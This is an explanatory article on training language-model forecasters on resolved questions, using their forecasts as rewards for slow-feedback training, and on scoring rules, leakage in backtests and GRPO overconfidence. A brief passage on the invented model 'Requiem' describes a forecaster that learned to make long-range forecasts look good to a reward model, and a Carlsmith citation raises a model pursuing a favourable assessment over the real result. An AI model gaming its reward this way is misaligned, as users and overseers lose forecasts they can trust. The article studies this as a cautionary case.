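# Training AI forecasters on resolved questions, and whether their forecasts can replace slow feedback

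## The problem of slow feedback and the proposal to forecast it away

Feedback is slow when it arrives long after the action it evaluates. Slow feedback makes it hard to train AI systems by trial and error, because each round of attempts must be judged before the next can start. One proposal is to train a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to forecast the delayed outcomes, and then to train other systems on its forecasts.

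For example, a bakery owner might ask an AI adviser for small businesses whether to open a second shop. The adviser could recommend opening one, waiting, or buying a delivery van instead. Nobody can tell whether the advice is good just by reading it. The bakery's accounts twelve months later would give a fair indication, because they would show whether profit rose.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, the training procedure scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and a small adjustment makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the system the policy, and one attempt, from its start to its reward, an episode. Episodes in mathematics or programming can be short because a computer can check the answer or run the code. The adviser's episode lasts a year if its reward comes from the accounts.

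### Why training cannot wait for the accounts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers nearly this case in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023). A company that wants a model to maximize profit over the next year could let the model act, wait a year, and then reward it based on the profit. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor strategy because "there isn't enough time". In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself, said he did not expect developers to run reinforcement learning over year-long episodes. He put the limit at "maybe" a week or a month.

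Slow feedback delays every round of training. In each round, the current policy produces a batch of attempts, the rewards come in, and the procedure adjusts the policy before the next batch. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,120 questions in batches of 32, which makes 160 rounds for one pass through the data. With a year's wait in each round, a run of that size would take 160 years. The developer could advise ten thousand bakeries at once, but this would only add data to each round, not shorten it.

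Many things besides the advice also affect the result over a year. Flour prices move, a rival opens across the road, the owner falls ill, and the single figure at the end reflects all of it. A commenter in the forum thread *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?* makes the general point that a longer task has more states and possibilities for the same reward, so it is harder to work out which action earned it.

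### The reward loop

Chatbot developers have already dealt with a different shortage, a lack of human judgement, by using a reward model, whose scores serve as the reward when they train another model. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the usual method. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The reward model learns to predict those preferences, then scores answers from the model being trained in the people's place. Developers can later collect more comparisons, using the improved model's answers, to refine the reward model.

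The proposal for slow feedback keeps this arrangement and puts real outcomes where the human preferences were. The reward model becomes a forecaster, a language model that gives probabilities for future events. The procedure then runs as a loop:

1. The policy acts. The adviser recommends a second shop.
2. The forecaster reads the bakery's situation and the recommendation. It gives a probability, say 0.62, that profit will be higher in twelve months if the owner follows the advice.
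3. The training procedure pays out 0.62 as the reward at once and adjusts the policy.
4. Twelve months later the accounts arrive. The real outcome, 1 or 0, scores the old forecast, and the score trains the forecaster.

The first three steps need no waiting, so training can repeat them many thousands of times before the first accounts come in. The forecaster can also score several recommendations for the bakery, which can follow only one. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that Turtel and colleagues use, needs several scores because the policy produces a group of answers to one prompt and the method reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the forecaster scores four recommendations at 0.62, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.35, the average is 0.50, and the adjustments push the policy towards the first two and away from the others.

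The forecaster can begin its training on resolved questions, which are questions about events whose outcomes are now known, so a forecast made as of an earlier date can be scored. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of such a question: an event, a criterion for deciding whether it happened, a resolution date, and a rule that the forecaster may use only information from before the moment of forecasting. For example, the forecaster might be asked "Will the central bank cut its rate by 30 June?" and given only news from before 1 June.

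A forecaster can train quickly on the past because the outcomes do not depend on its forecasts. Once a central bank's decision is known, it can be used to score any number of new forecasts. An adviser cannot train this way, because its advice changes the outcome. Old accounts show what happened to bakeries that followed the advice they got, but not what would have happened under the different advice the adviser would give after further training.

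The immediate reward is a weaker signal than the accounts would be. Carlsmith discusses a similar loop, in which developers reward a model according to their own assessment of whether its short-term behaviour is leading to the long-term result. Such assessments are "noisier" than a reward that depends on the actual consequences. A developer might see that a company is on course to succeed in three years but miss the harm it will do to others on the way, which the consequence-based reward could reflect. It is also uncertain whether the model would learn to pursue the long-term result or only a favourable assessment. Turtel and colleagues make a related criticism of language models used as judges, which re-read information the policy already had and pass their biases into the reward. This criticism does not apply while their forecaster is being trained, because resolved events provide new evidence.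 But when the forecaster rewards the adviser, it is such a judge, and anything it adds comes from the outcomes it was trained on earlier.

### Scoring a forecast

To train the forecaster, the developer needs a rule that scores its probability against the outcome. If p is the forecast probability and y is 1 when the event happened and 0 when it did not, the Brier score is (p − y)², and lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is log p if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it did not. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

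Suppose one forecaster gives 0.8 to the event that the bakery's profit rises, and another gives 0.6. With natural logarithms the scores are:

| Forecast | Brier score if profit rises | Brier score if it does not | Log score if profit rises | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |

The bolder forecast gains more when the event happens and loses more when it does not. The Brier and log scores differ mostly at the extremes. If a forecast gives a probability of 0.999 to an event that does not happen, the Brier penalty is 0.998 and can never exceed 1, while the log score is −6.9 and falls without limit as the forecast approaches certainty. Turtel and colleagues use the log score as their reward and keep all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999.

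Both rules are proper. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the term, a forecaster facing a proper rule gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it really holds, and the rule is strictly proper if no other report does as well. (Their version of the Brier score is a reward to maximize and sums over both possible outcomes, so for a yes-or-no event it has the opposite sign and twice the size.) For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Let q be the probability that the forecaster really holds and p the one it reports. The expected score is

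q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the report. The squared gap reaches its minimum, zero, only when p equals q.

Some natural-looking rules fail this test. One scores the forecaster by the probability it gave to what happened. A forecaster that believes an event is 70% likely would expect a score of 0.58 from reporting 70% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and 0.70 from reporting 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Gneiting and Raftery call a rule of this form the linear score and show that it is improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

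A proper scoring rule gives the right incentive on average, but a single outcome can favor the worse forecast. If the true chance that profit rises is 60%, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected Brier score of 0.28 and a forecast of 0.6 has 0.24 (lower is better), yet the 0.8 forecast scores better whenever profit rises, which is 60% of the time. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of outcome rewards, which are often late and noisy and can favor a lucky guess over a well-supported forecast. Training therefore needs many resolved questions, which is one more reason to prefer those that resolve soon.

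### Calibration and its limits

A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events it puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is only part of what makes a forecaster good.

If 60 of 100 bakeries will see their profit rise, a forecaster that knows only this overall rate gives every bakery a 60% chance. It is perfectly calibrated, and its average Brier score is 0.24. A better-informed forecaster gives fifty of the bakeries a 90% chance, and 45 of them succeed. It gives the other fifty a 30% chance, and 15 of them succeed. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its average Brier score is 0.15. The second forecaster is sharper, meaning that its forecasts are more concentrated, which for a yes-or-no event means closer to 0 or 1. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend judging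 forecasters by their sharpness, provided they are calibrated. In their simulation of 10,000 forecasts, a standard calibration check was passed equally well by an ideal forecaster, who used all the available information, and a "climatological" forecaster, who ignored the current weather and always issued the long-run distribution. Proper scores such as the Brier score reward both calibration and sharpness, so the better-informed bakery forecaster gets the better (lower) score.

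An uninformative forecaster is useless for the reward loop, however well calibrated it is. If it gives 0.60 to all four recommendations for a bakery, each reward equals the group's average and the adviser learns nothing. Even the sharper forecaster would not help if it gave city-centre bakeries 90% and suburban ones 30% whatever the advice, because all four recommendations to a given bakery would still earn the same reward. The loop needs a forecaster that can distinguish good advice from bad for the same client, and neither calibration nor the overall Brier score establishes that.

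This point matters more at long horizons (the horizon is the time between a forecast and the resolution of its question). Gneiting and Raftery note that climatological forecasts, which use the long-run rate, do not depend on the horizon and are calibrated by construction. A forecaster that knows nothing specific about the coming year can therefore be as well calibrated a year ahead as a day ahead by forecasting that rate.

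### The regress

The loop spares the adviser the wait for outcomes by relying on the forecaster's predictions. A one-year forecast is a sound substitute for a one-year outcome only if the forecaster is accurate a year ahead. Direct evidence of that accuracy comes from one-year forecasts that have resolved, each of which took a year to do so. The regress is the worry that a forecaster brought in to replace slow outcomes must itself be trained and tested on slow outcomes.

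Training on old questions, whose year has already passed, solves only part of the problem. A language model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its original training text contains nothing, and a question whose answer appears in that text tests memory. Turtel and colleagues therefore train only on events that resolved after the cutoff. For a clean one-year question, the forecast date must also fall after the cutoff, because otherwise the training text covers part of the year the model has to predict. Clean one-year questions with known answers exist only for models whose cutoff is at least a year old, so training a forecaster on them still requires a one-year wait after its cutoff. One such wait would still be much better than 160, since a trained forecaster can supply the reward for any number of adjustments to the adviser. The dispute is over whether that one wait can also be avoided.

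One answer to the regress is that forecasting is a general skill, which models can learn from questions that resolve quickly. Finding the relevant evidence, starting from how often similar events happen and resisting overconfidence are useful whether an event is three weeks or a year away. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the ultimate goal of such training as good search and reasoning that the model carries over to new questions. Turtel and colleagues trained a model at horizons of days to several weeks, and it also improved on 293 questions that people had written independently for the forecasting site Metaculus. This shows transfer to other people's questions, but the answer to the regress also requires transfer to much longer horizons. If yearly outcomes depend mainly on slow developments that three-week questions never test,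 practice on those questions will teach a model little about them.

The other answer is that the skill may carry over, but trust in the slow forecasts must still wait for slow outcomes. Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, illustrates the danger with an invented model called Requiem. Its forecasts for one and two weeks ahead are extremely well calibrated, and at one month it beats the best human forecasters. In August 2032, its users ask about an election three months away. Requiem gives more polished reasoning than usual, but its forecast soon proves wrong, even on intermediate events it should have predicted correctly. During training, only forecasts that resolved within about a month had been scored against real outcomes. A reward model had graded the longer ones without waiting for the outcomes, so Requiem had learned to make them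 look good.

Requiem is a thought experiment, and its fault comes from grading long-range forecasts by their appearance, which a developer could avoid. But users of a forecaster with a different fault could face the same problem. Requiem's users saw an excellent short-range record and could not tell from it that the long-range forecasts were flawed. Arun's own remedy, a chain of shorter forecasts in which each predicts the next, still needs the real outcome at its end.

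Human forecasting provides little evidence of how well accuracy on short-range forecasts predicts accuracy on long-range ones. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because they were often too imprecise to be judged for accuracy.

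## Making the questions and hiding the future from the model

A model with a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 was not trained on news from that autumn, so a developer can ask it to forecast an event from that autumn and score the answer at once. This removes most of the waiting from the forecaster's training. It also lets researchers run a backtest, a quick test in which the forecaster answers questions that have already resolved.

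Preparing a question takes four steps:

1. The developer takes a question with a definite answer from a forecasting site, or generates one from the news.
2. The developer fixes a forecast date.
3. A search system gives the model documents from before that date and no others.
4. Later documents settle what happened, and a scoring rule compares the outcome with the forecast.

*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for running backtests, includes a question only if its forecast date is on or after the model's knowledge cutoff and before the resolution date. Otherwise the training text or the retrieved documents could reveal the answer. Information from after the forecast date that reaches the forecaster and inflates its score is called leakage.

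### Questions from forecasting sites

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) described what the researchers believed was the first automated system to come near the combined forecast of a human crowd. They collected questions from five sites, including Metaculus and Polymarket, a prediction market where traders bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. They kept 5,516 yes-or-no questions after removing vague, personal and little-traded ones. Their main system used versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with knowledge cutoffs no later than April 2023. All 914 test questions opened after 1 June 2023, all training questions resolved before that date, and the researchers dropped any question that spanned it.

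The researchers simulated forecasts on up to five dates per question, most of them soon after it opened. For a question open for 70 days, about the average, their formula gives dates roughly 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69 days after the opening. On each date, a language model broke the question into parts and wrote search queries. For an election, these covered campaign finances and economic indicators as well as polls. Two news services returned articles, and GPT-3.5 rated their relevance and summarized the most relevant ones. GPT-4 then restated the question, gave arguments for and against the event happening, weighed them, checked its estimate for overconfidence, and compared it with how often such events happen. A second copy of GPT-4, fine-tuned on forecasts that beat the crowd, also answered. The system drew three forecasts from each copy and averaged the six after trimming the extremes.

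The system's Brier score was 0.179, against 0.149 for the crowd (lower is better, and a forecaster that always says 50% gets 0.25). The best model without news scored 0.208, so retrieval and the added reasoning steps closed about half the gap. The system scored slightly better than the crowd, 0.238 against 0.240, on the roughly half of forecasts where the crowd was unsure, with a forecast between 30% and 70%. On the 22% of all forecasts that were also made early and with at least five relevant articles, it scored 0.240 against 0.247. The models are long out of date, but later work has kept the same basic test design.

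### Questions from the news

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) give three reasons for generating questions from news reports instead of using ones people have written. People write too few questions to train a model on a large scale. Yes-or-no questions make a noisy reward, because bad reasoning reaches the right answer about half the time. Each forecasting site also has its own bias; Polymarket, for example, leans towards sport and cryptocurrency prices. Their dataset, OpenForesight, holds about 52,000 questions with short written answers. They later used the same method to make the question "Who will be confirmed as the new prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July ..."

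The researchers began with 248,321 articles from five news outlets, published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model wrote three questions from each article, about 745,000 in all. Another rejected 60% of them, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer, and then picked the best remaining question from each article. More than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer, despite instructions to avoid this. The second model rewrote those passages, and a text search removed questions that still revealed the answer. The researchers then dropped questions with numerical answers and questions that resolved before 2024, which left 52,183.

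Cleaning the questions made a large difference. Training a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training it instead on the same number of questions with the giveaways removed made it better, and training it on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved it more.

Chandak and colleagues took news articles from a public archive that stores pages in monthly snapshots, so later edits cannot change the stored text. They used only articles from at least a month before each question's resolution date, because newspapers sometimes report an event late and a question can seem open when its answer is already public. Even with that gap, giving the models they tried five short news passages raised accuracy by 9 to 18%. For the test questions, a model with web search looked for the earliest date on which the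 answer was available. This search, a check that each question was answerable, and a manual review cut 1,000 candidates to 302. The training questions were not filtered this way because of the cost.

Turtel and colleagues generate each question from a collection of news frozen at the forecast date, and ask about something expected to happen later. The question-writer does not know the outcome, so the wording cannot give it away. They also restrict what the forecaster reads with what they call a temporal mask, which admits only articles with a publisher's timestamp up to the forecast date and excludes those with missing or ambiguous times. A separate model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads later articles and decides what happened. It never sees the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise to the rewards but cannot favour a particular forecast. The researchers discard any question that this model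 cannot settle with high confidence. That may remove many questions about events that did not happen, since newspapers seldom report that something failed to occur.

Both kinds of dataset become outdated. A newer model's training text may cover the same events, in which case the developer must build a new dataset from later news.

### A fixed summary or a set of tools

In the set-ups above, the forecaster reads what a search system has chosen. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) found signs that this limits what training can achieve. The thesis used the 512 most heavily traded questions on Polymarket, each with a few paragraphs of background from a web-connected model. Levy trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to match the current market price, which stood in for the unknown outcome. Bigger models normally forecast better, but after training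 all three sizes levelled off at about the same performance. The best and worst runs both came from the largest model.

Levy concludes that the summaries held the models back, and the models' errors support this. One summary wrongly implied that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had collapsed in a way that settled the question, and the trained model answered 100% while the market stood near zero. But the evidence is thin, with only two runs for each size. Some of the levelling-off may also come from a ceiling in the scoring. Levy used cross-entropy, a version of the log score with the market price in place of the outcome, and even a forecast that exactly matches a price of 70% scores −0.61 on it, not zero.

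The alternative is to let the model search for itself, with tools that return nothing from after the forecast date. In the thesis, Levy tried this with a tool for reading old versions of Wikipedia articles, and the models ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy later built a fuller "cached internet", in which searches cover Wikipedia's past versions and a news archive, page requests return the Wayback Machine's stored copies, and data series such as share prices stop at the forecast date. A model trained with these tools kept improving throughout training. It did better with live tools than with the date-limited ones, so the restrictions do withhold some useful information.

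*AlphaBet* (2026) uses a smaller set of tools: one searches a fixed collection of articles, one reads an article in full, and one runs calculations. The reading tool blocks any article that was published after the forecast date or that the model's own searches have not returned.

### How later information gets in

Many backtests have relied on a search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, asking for pages from before each question opened. About a third of the pages contained later information. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

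The leaks had several causes. For a question about North Korean missile launches before 2024, asked as of November 2021, the filter returned a database first published in 2017 that its owners had updated through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article that was harmless except for a sidebar linking to news of a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also leak an answer by not listing an event. For example, a timeline of US-Iran relations that runs to 2025 and lists no war answers the question "Will there be a US-Iran war by 2024?"

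Search rankings can leak information about the future even when the pages themselves have not been altered. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a search for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, although the date acquired that meaning only with the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently displayed the city's virology institute. Today's search engine ranks old pages by what later proved important, so checking each page's text does not fix the problem. The paper suggests using simple word-matching or an older ranking model, though this would make the results somewhat worse.

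The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A backtest run in 2025 can include the question because her death in 2022 settled it. A "yes" could not have resolved until 2026, when she would have turned 100, so a forecaster that knows the date of the test can deduce "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early in this way. The effect on their result is probably small, because going from 50% forecasts to perfect ones on all of those questions would have changed the system's average Brier score by only about 0.01.

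Questions written from news reports have a related bias, because the news covers what happened. One dataset that Paleka and colleagues examined includes a question nobody would have thought to ask beforehand: whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Even weak classifiers exploited such shortcuts to answer more than 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly. A forecaster trained on them could learn that strange events usually happen when someone asks about them.

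Finally, the model may remember the outcome. Developers publish cutoff dates as guidance for users, and these dates do not guarantee that the model knows nothing later. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023, which denied knowing of any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. (They could not rule out a guess, because the press was already discussing a meeting in October.)

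Both news-based training sets may include events that the models had already read about. Turtel and colleagues report that all their training events resolved after the cutoff of their model, one of Alibaba's Qwen3 family. But Chandak and colleagues, who also trained Qwen3 models, found no official cutoff, and the models gave inconsistent dates when asked. The only firm limit is the release of the weights in April 2025. Turtel and colleagues' training forecasts run from July 2024 to January 2025, and the questions in Chandak and colleagues' training set, OpenForesight, resolved between January 2024 and April 2025, so training may have rewarded recall as well as forecasting. Chandak and colleagues' test questions avoid this problem because they date from May to August 2025, after the release. Turtel and colleagues' test forecasts start in February 2025, but before training their model scored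 between 0.24 and 0.25 on them, little better than a constant forecast of 50%, which suggests that it remembered few of the answers.

Training on resolved questions can also reveal later events to the model. A model trained on the result of an election can easily "forecast" the primaries that came before it. Paleka and colleagues point out that sorting the questions by date prevents this but teaches only short-range forecasting, because the model has always been trained on the latest events before each question. Chandak and colleagues compared date order with random order and saw no notable difference.

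### How much leakage inflates scores

How much leaks improve a model's score depends on the questions and on what the researchers compare. El Lahib and colleagues found that a model's Brier score improved from 0.242 with clean pages to 0.108 with pages that had strong leaks. They had chosen the 93 questions because each had at least one page that revealed the answer, so leaks would improve the score less in the average backtest.

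Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, let five models search the live web for the answers to 61 resolved questions. They then repeated the test with a language model removing every result that carried a later date or revealed the answer. Scores fell by 25 to 37 points on a scale of 0 to 100. This drop may overstate how much unfiltered search inflates scores, because the filter is given the correct answer and can remove a legitimate early article that happened to point to it.

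Ma and colleagues avoided this problem with a filter that sees neither the question nor the answer, only the search result and the forecast date. They ran four models on the same 300 questions with no search, with a date limit and the filter, and with a date limit alone:

| Model | No search | Date limit and filter | Date limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45 | 56 | 72 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 58 | 73 |
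| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42 | 61 | 73 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41 | 59 | 72 |

Removing the filter raised scores by 13 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, where higher is better. In the main benchmark, which used the filter, 11 points separated the best of 27 model configurations from the worst, so an undisclosed difference in filtering could affect scores more than the choice of model. Ma and colleagues do not attribute the whole rise to leakage, because the filter also discarded legitimate material such as schedules of coming events. In a separate check of 10,000 results that had passed the filter, 1.37% still contained later facts.

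The middle column also shows that leak-free search helps a great deal, whereas in El Lahib and colleagues' test, leak-free pages were barely better than no pages. The forecast date probably explains the difference. El Lahib and colleagues limited the search to pages from before the question opened, while Ma and colleagues allowed pages up to the day before resolution, when the news is most informative.

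Leaked facts may also appear in a model's reasoning without changing its forecast much. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split the reasoning into single claims, dated each one, and measured how much the forecast depended on it. On questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, where memory could not help, 17 to 19% of the decisive reasoning relied on later information when the models used date-limited search, compared with less than 1% without search. The researchers then had a system check every claim and discard those it could not date to before the forecast. On a larger set of older questions, this cut the leaked share by 83 to 89% and worsened the Brier score by no more than 0.015, so much of the leaked information in that test had done little to improve the score.

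Memory is harder to measure than search because nobody can switch it off. The usual check compares a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff and treats better scores on the earlier events as a sign of recall. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They applied it to five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. The check flagged four of the five, although none could have memorized the outcomes. A model legitimately knows more about the weeks just after its cutoff than about later months, which produces the same pattern as leakage. More questions would not help, because scores alone cannot separate skill from leakage. A measured Brier score of 0.15 could come from skill alone, or from a score of 0.25 that leakage improved by 0.10.

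Zhang and Stadie also show why faint memories matter. Let b be the Brier score of the honest forecast, and suppose that memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome. The remaining error is (1 − w) times as large, so the score becomes (1 − w)²b. The improvement is

b − (1 − w)²b = b × w(2 − w).

Suppose a model would forecast 0.4 without leakage and the event happens, so b is 0.36. If a memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to 1, to 0.7, the score falls to 0.09, which is three quarters of the possible improvement. The formula also implies that leakage improves the score most on surprising outcomes, where b is large.

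A researcher needs an outside reference to separate a model's recall of outcomes from its legitimate knowledge. One reference is the model's training cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually across that date, while memory of outcomes ends there, so a sudden jump in the Brier score at the cutoff indicates leakage. Another reference is a comparable model that cannot have seen the outcomes. If the comparison gives an estimate of how much recall lowered the overall Brier score, the researcher adds that amount to the measured score to correct it.

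Zhang and Stadie tested these methods by planting leaks. They trained two copies of a model on the same text, including articles about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's articles. The other copy's Brier score was about 0.01 better on questions where it had read a single article stating the outcome, and 0.063 better where it had read 64. The jump at the cutoff correctly revealed the leak, but at 0.052 it was about twice the average inflation per question, so it is better evidence that a leak exists than of how much to correct.

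Among current commercial models, they found one clear case of leakage, a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, based on only 60 questions before that date. The jump applies to questions near the cutoff, so it can't be used to correct the model's overall score. They found no significant leakage in five other models that the usual check would have flagged, but the smallest effects their tests could reliably detect were about 0.05 to 0.11. Halawi and colleagues' system trailed the human crowd by 0.03, so a leak too small for these tests to detect could still reverse such a comparison.

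### What to check in a backtest

Since corrections after the fact are this rough, a reader has to judge a backtest mainly by how its designers kept later information out. The most useful checks are these:

- The forecast dates fall after the model's release, or at least a few months after its stated cutoff. For a model that runs on a company's servers, the company's standing instructions can also contain later news. Paleka and colleagues cite reports that those for Anthropic's Claude mentioned the January 2025 presidential inauguration, two months after the model's cutoff.
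- Every possible answer could have resolved by the day of the test, and whoever wrote the question did not know the outcome.
- The documents come from stored copies, or the researchers checked their text as well as their dates. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four layers of protection: a date-limited search, a language model that looks for later content, data tools that stop at the forecast date, and a block on the websites that announce the answers. People should also inspect a sample of what gets through.
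- The researchers publish scores without search, and with and without their filters, on the same questions.
- If they claim that the model matches human forecasters, the model did not have access to the humans' forecasts. Levy found the market price, or a figure close to it, in 8 of 1,024 background summaries.
- The test covers several separate periods. Many questions about 2025 depended on who won the American presidential election of 2024. A model that simply assumed the right winner would look excellent in that period, and Paleka and colleagues warn that picking the top scorer among many models favours such lucky bets.
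- The same system has also forecast events that were still open. Chai and colleagues found that scores in their filtered backtest correlated strongly with scores on a live benchmark. This supports using the backtest to rank systems, although a strong correlation could still hide an equal inflation of every score.

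## Training the forecaster on outcomes

With a set of resolved questions and date-limited documents, a developer can train the forecaster by reinforcement learning, using a proper scoring rule as the reward. Most published training runs use GRPO or a close variant, but omit a standard step that would push the forecasts towards 0 and 1. The trained models forecast clearly better than before training. Much of the gain comes from better calibration, and less from better distinguishing events that will happen from those that will not.

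### One training step

Suppose the question is whether a central bank will cut its rate by 30 June, and the model has news from before 1 June. A GRPO step then has four parts:

1. The model answers the question several times. Chance plays a part in what it writes, so the reasoning and the final probabilities differ. Suppose it gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.
2. The scoring rule compares each probability with the outcome. For the Brier score the reward is −(p − y)², with a minus sign because training maximizes the reward.
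3. The procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. Researchers call the difference the advantage.
4. The procedure adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write the answers with a positive advantage and less likely to write the others. Larger advantages cause larger adjustments.

| Forecast | Reward if the bank cuts | Advantage if the bank cuts | Reward if it does not | Advantage if it does not |
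|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.64 | −0.34 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| 0.4 | −0.36 | −0.06 | −0.16 | +0.14 |
| 0.6 | −0.16 | +0.14 | −0.36 | −0.06 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | +0.26 | −0.64 | −0.34 |

The adjustment applies to everything the model wrote, including its reasoning and any search queries, because the reward does not show which sentence led to the good forecast.

Subtracting the average removes the effect of a question's difficulty. When every forecast in the group gives the actual outcome a low probability, all the rewards are low, and without the subtraction the model would become less likely to repeat even the best forecast. *AlphaBet* includes a proof that the subtraction does not change the direction of the average adjustment. It only multiplies the adjustment by 1 − 1/G for a group of G forecasts, because each forecast's own reward is part of the average. With four forecasts, the adjustment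 is 3/4 of its original size.

### Learning from a single outcome

If the true chance of a rate cut is 20%, the bank will still cut in one out of five such cases, and the training step will then push the model towards 0.8, the worst of the four forecasts. Over many similar questions, however, training favours the 0.2 forecast. Its average advantage is 0.2 × (−0.34) + 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.14, compared with 0.10, −0.02 and −0.22 for the forecasts of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

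The noise in a single question is large compared with what the model has to learn from it. On average, a forecast of 0.2 scores 0.04 higher than a forecast of 0.4. On any one question, it scores either 0.12 higher or 0.28 lower, and the standard deviation of this difference is 0.16, four times the average. Over n independent questions, the standard deviation of the average difference falls to 0.16/√n. This is 0.028 for a batch of 32, which gives only a rough indication of which forecast is better, and 0.005 for a thousand questions, which give a clear one. If many of the questions depend on the same event, such as an election, they provide less information than the same number of independent questions.

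Sampling more forecasts for each question does not remove this noise, since they all share one outcome. Training on the same questions again does not help either, and may do harm. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) showed their model each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes led to severe overfitting, in which the model learned what had happened instead of how to forecast it. Chandak and colleagues, however, made five passes over their training questions. *Forecasting with RL*, a public training recipe from the AI company Thinking Machines, makes two passes over 1,024 questions but gets most of its improvement from the first.

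### Why standard GRPO makes forecasts too extreme

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which puts all questions on a common scale and makes training steadier. In forecasting, the division has a harmful side effect, because that standard deviation depends on which outcome occurred.

Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.2 and all the model's forecasts lie close to 0.2. Raising a forecast by 0.01 improves its Brier score by about 0.016 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.004 if it does not. Weighted by probability, the average gain is 0.2 × 0.016 = 0.0032 and the average loss is 0.8 × 0.004 = 0.0032. These cancel, so on average training does not push the forecasts away from the true probability.

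The spread of the group's rewards is likewise four times as large when the event happens as when it does not. Dividing by the spread makes the two adjustments equal. Training then pushes the model's forecasts up in 20% of cases and down by the same amount in the other 80%, so they fall below 0.2.

*AlphaBet* gives a formula for the probability that the altered rewards favour, which it calls the tilted target. Let qₖ be the probability of outcome k that the model's evidence supports, and σₖ the standard deviation of the rewards across its forecasts when k occurs. A small constant ε prevents division by zero. For large groups, the target for outcome k is

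q̃ₖ = [qₖ / (σₖ + ε)] ÷ Σⱼ [qⱼ / (σⱼ + ε)],

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. In the example the two spreads are in the ratio 1.6 to 0.4. Leaving out ε, the target is

(0.2/1.6) ÷ (0.2/1.6 + 0.8/0.4) = 0.125 ÷ 2.125 ≈ 0.06.

The log score gives the same result, because its spreads have the same ratio, 5 to 1.25. The target also keeps moving, and once the forecasts gather around 0.06, the formula puts it below 0.02. Bereket and Leskovec had described this effect for yes-or-no questions in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), where the bias towards overconfident forecasts grows as the model becomes more overconfident. With more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten the forecast or shift probability between outcomes, depending on the spreads.

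The remedy is to subtract the average and skip the division. In the 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues tried both versions. With the division, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. Many of the forecasts made with the division were exactly 0 or 1. For instance, the model gave a probability of 0.000 that President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press appearance with President Macron.

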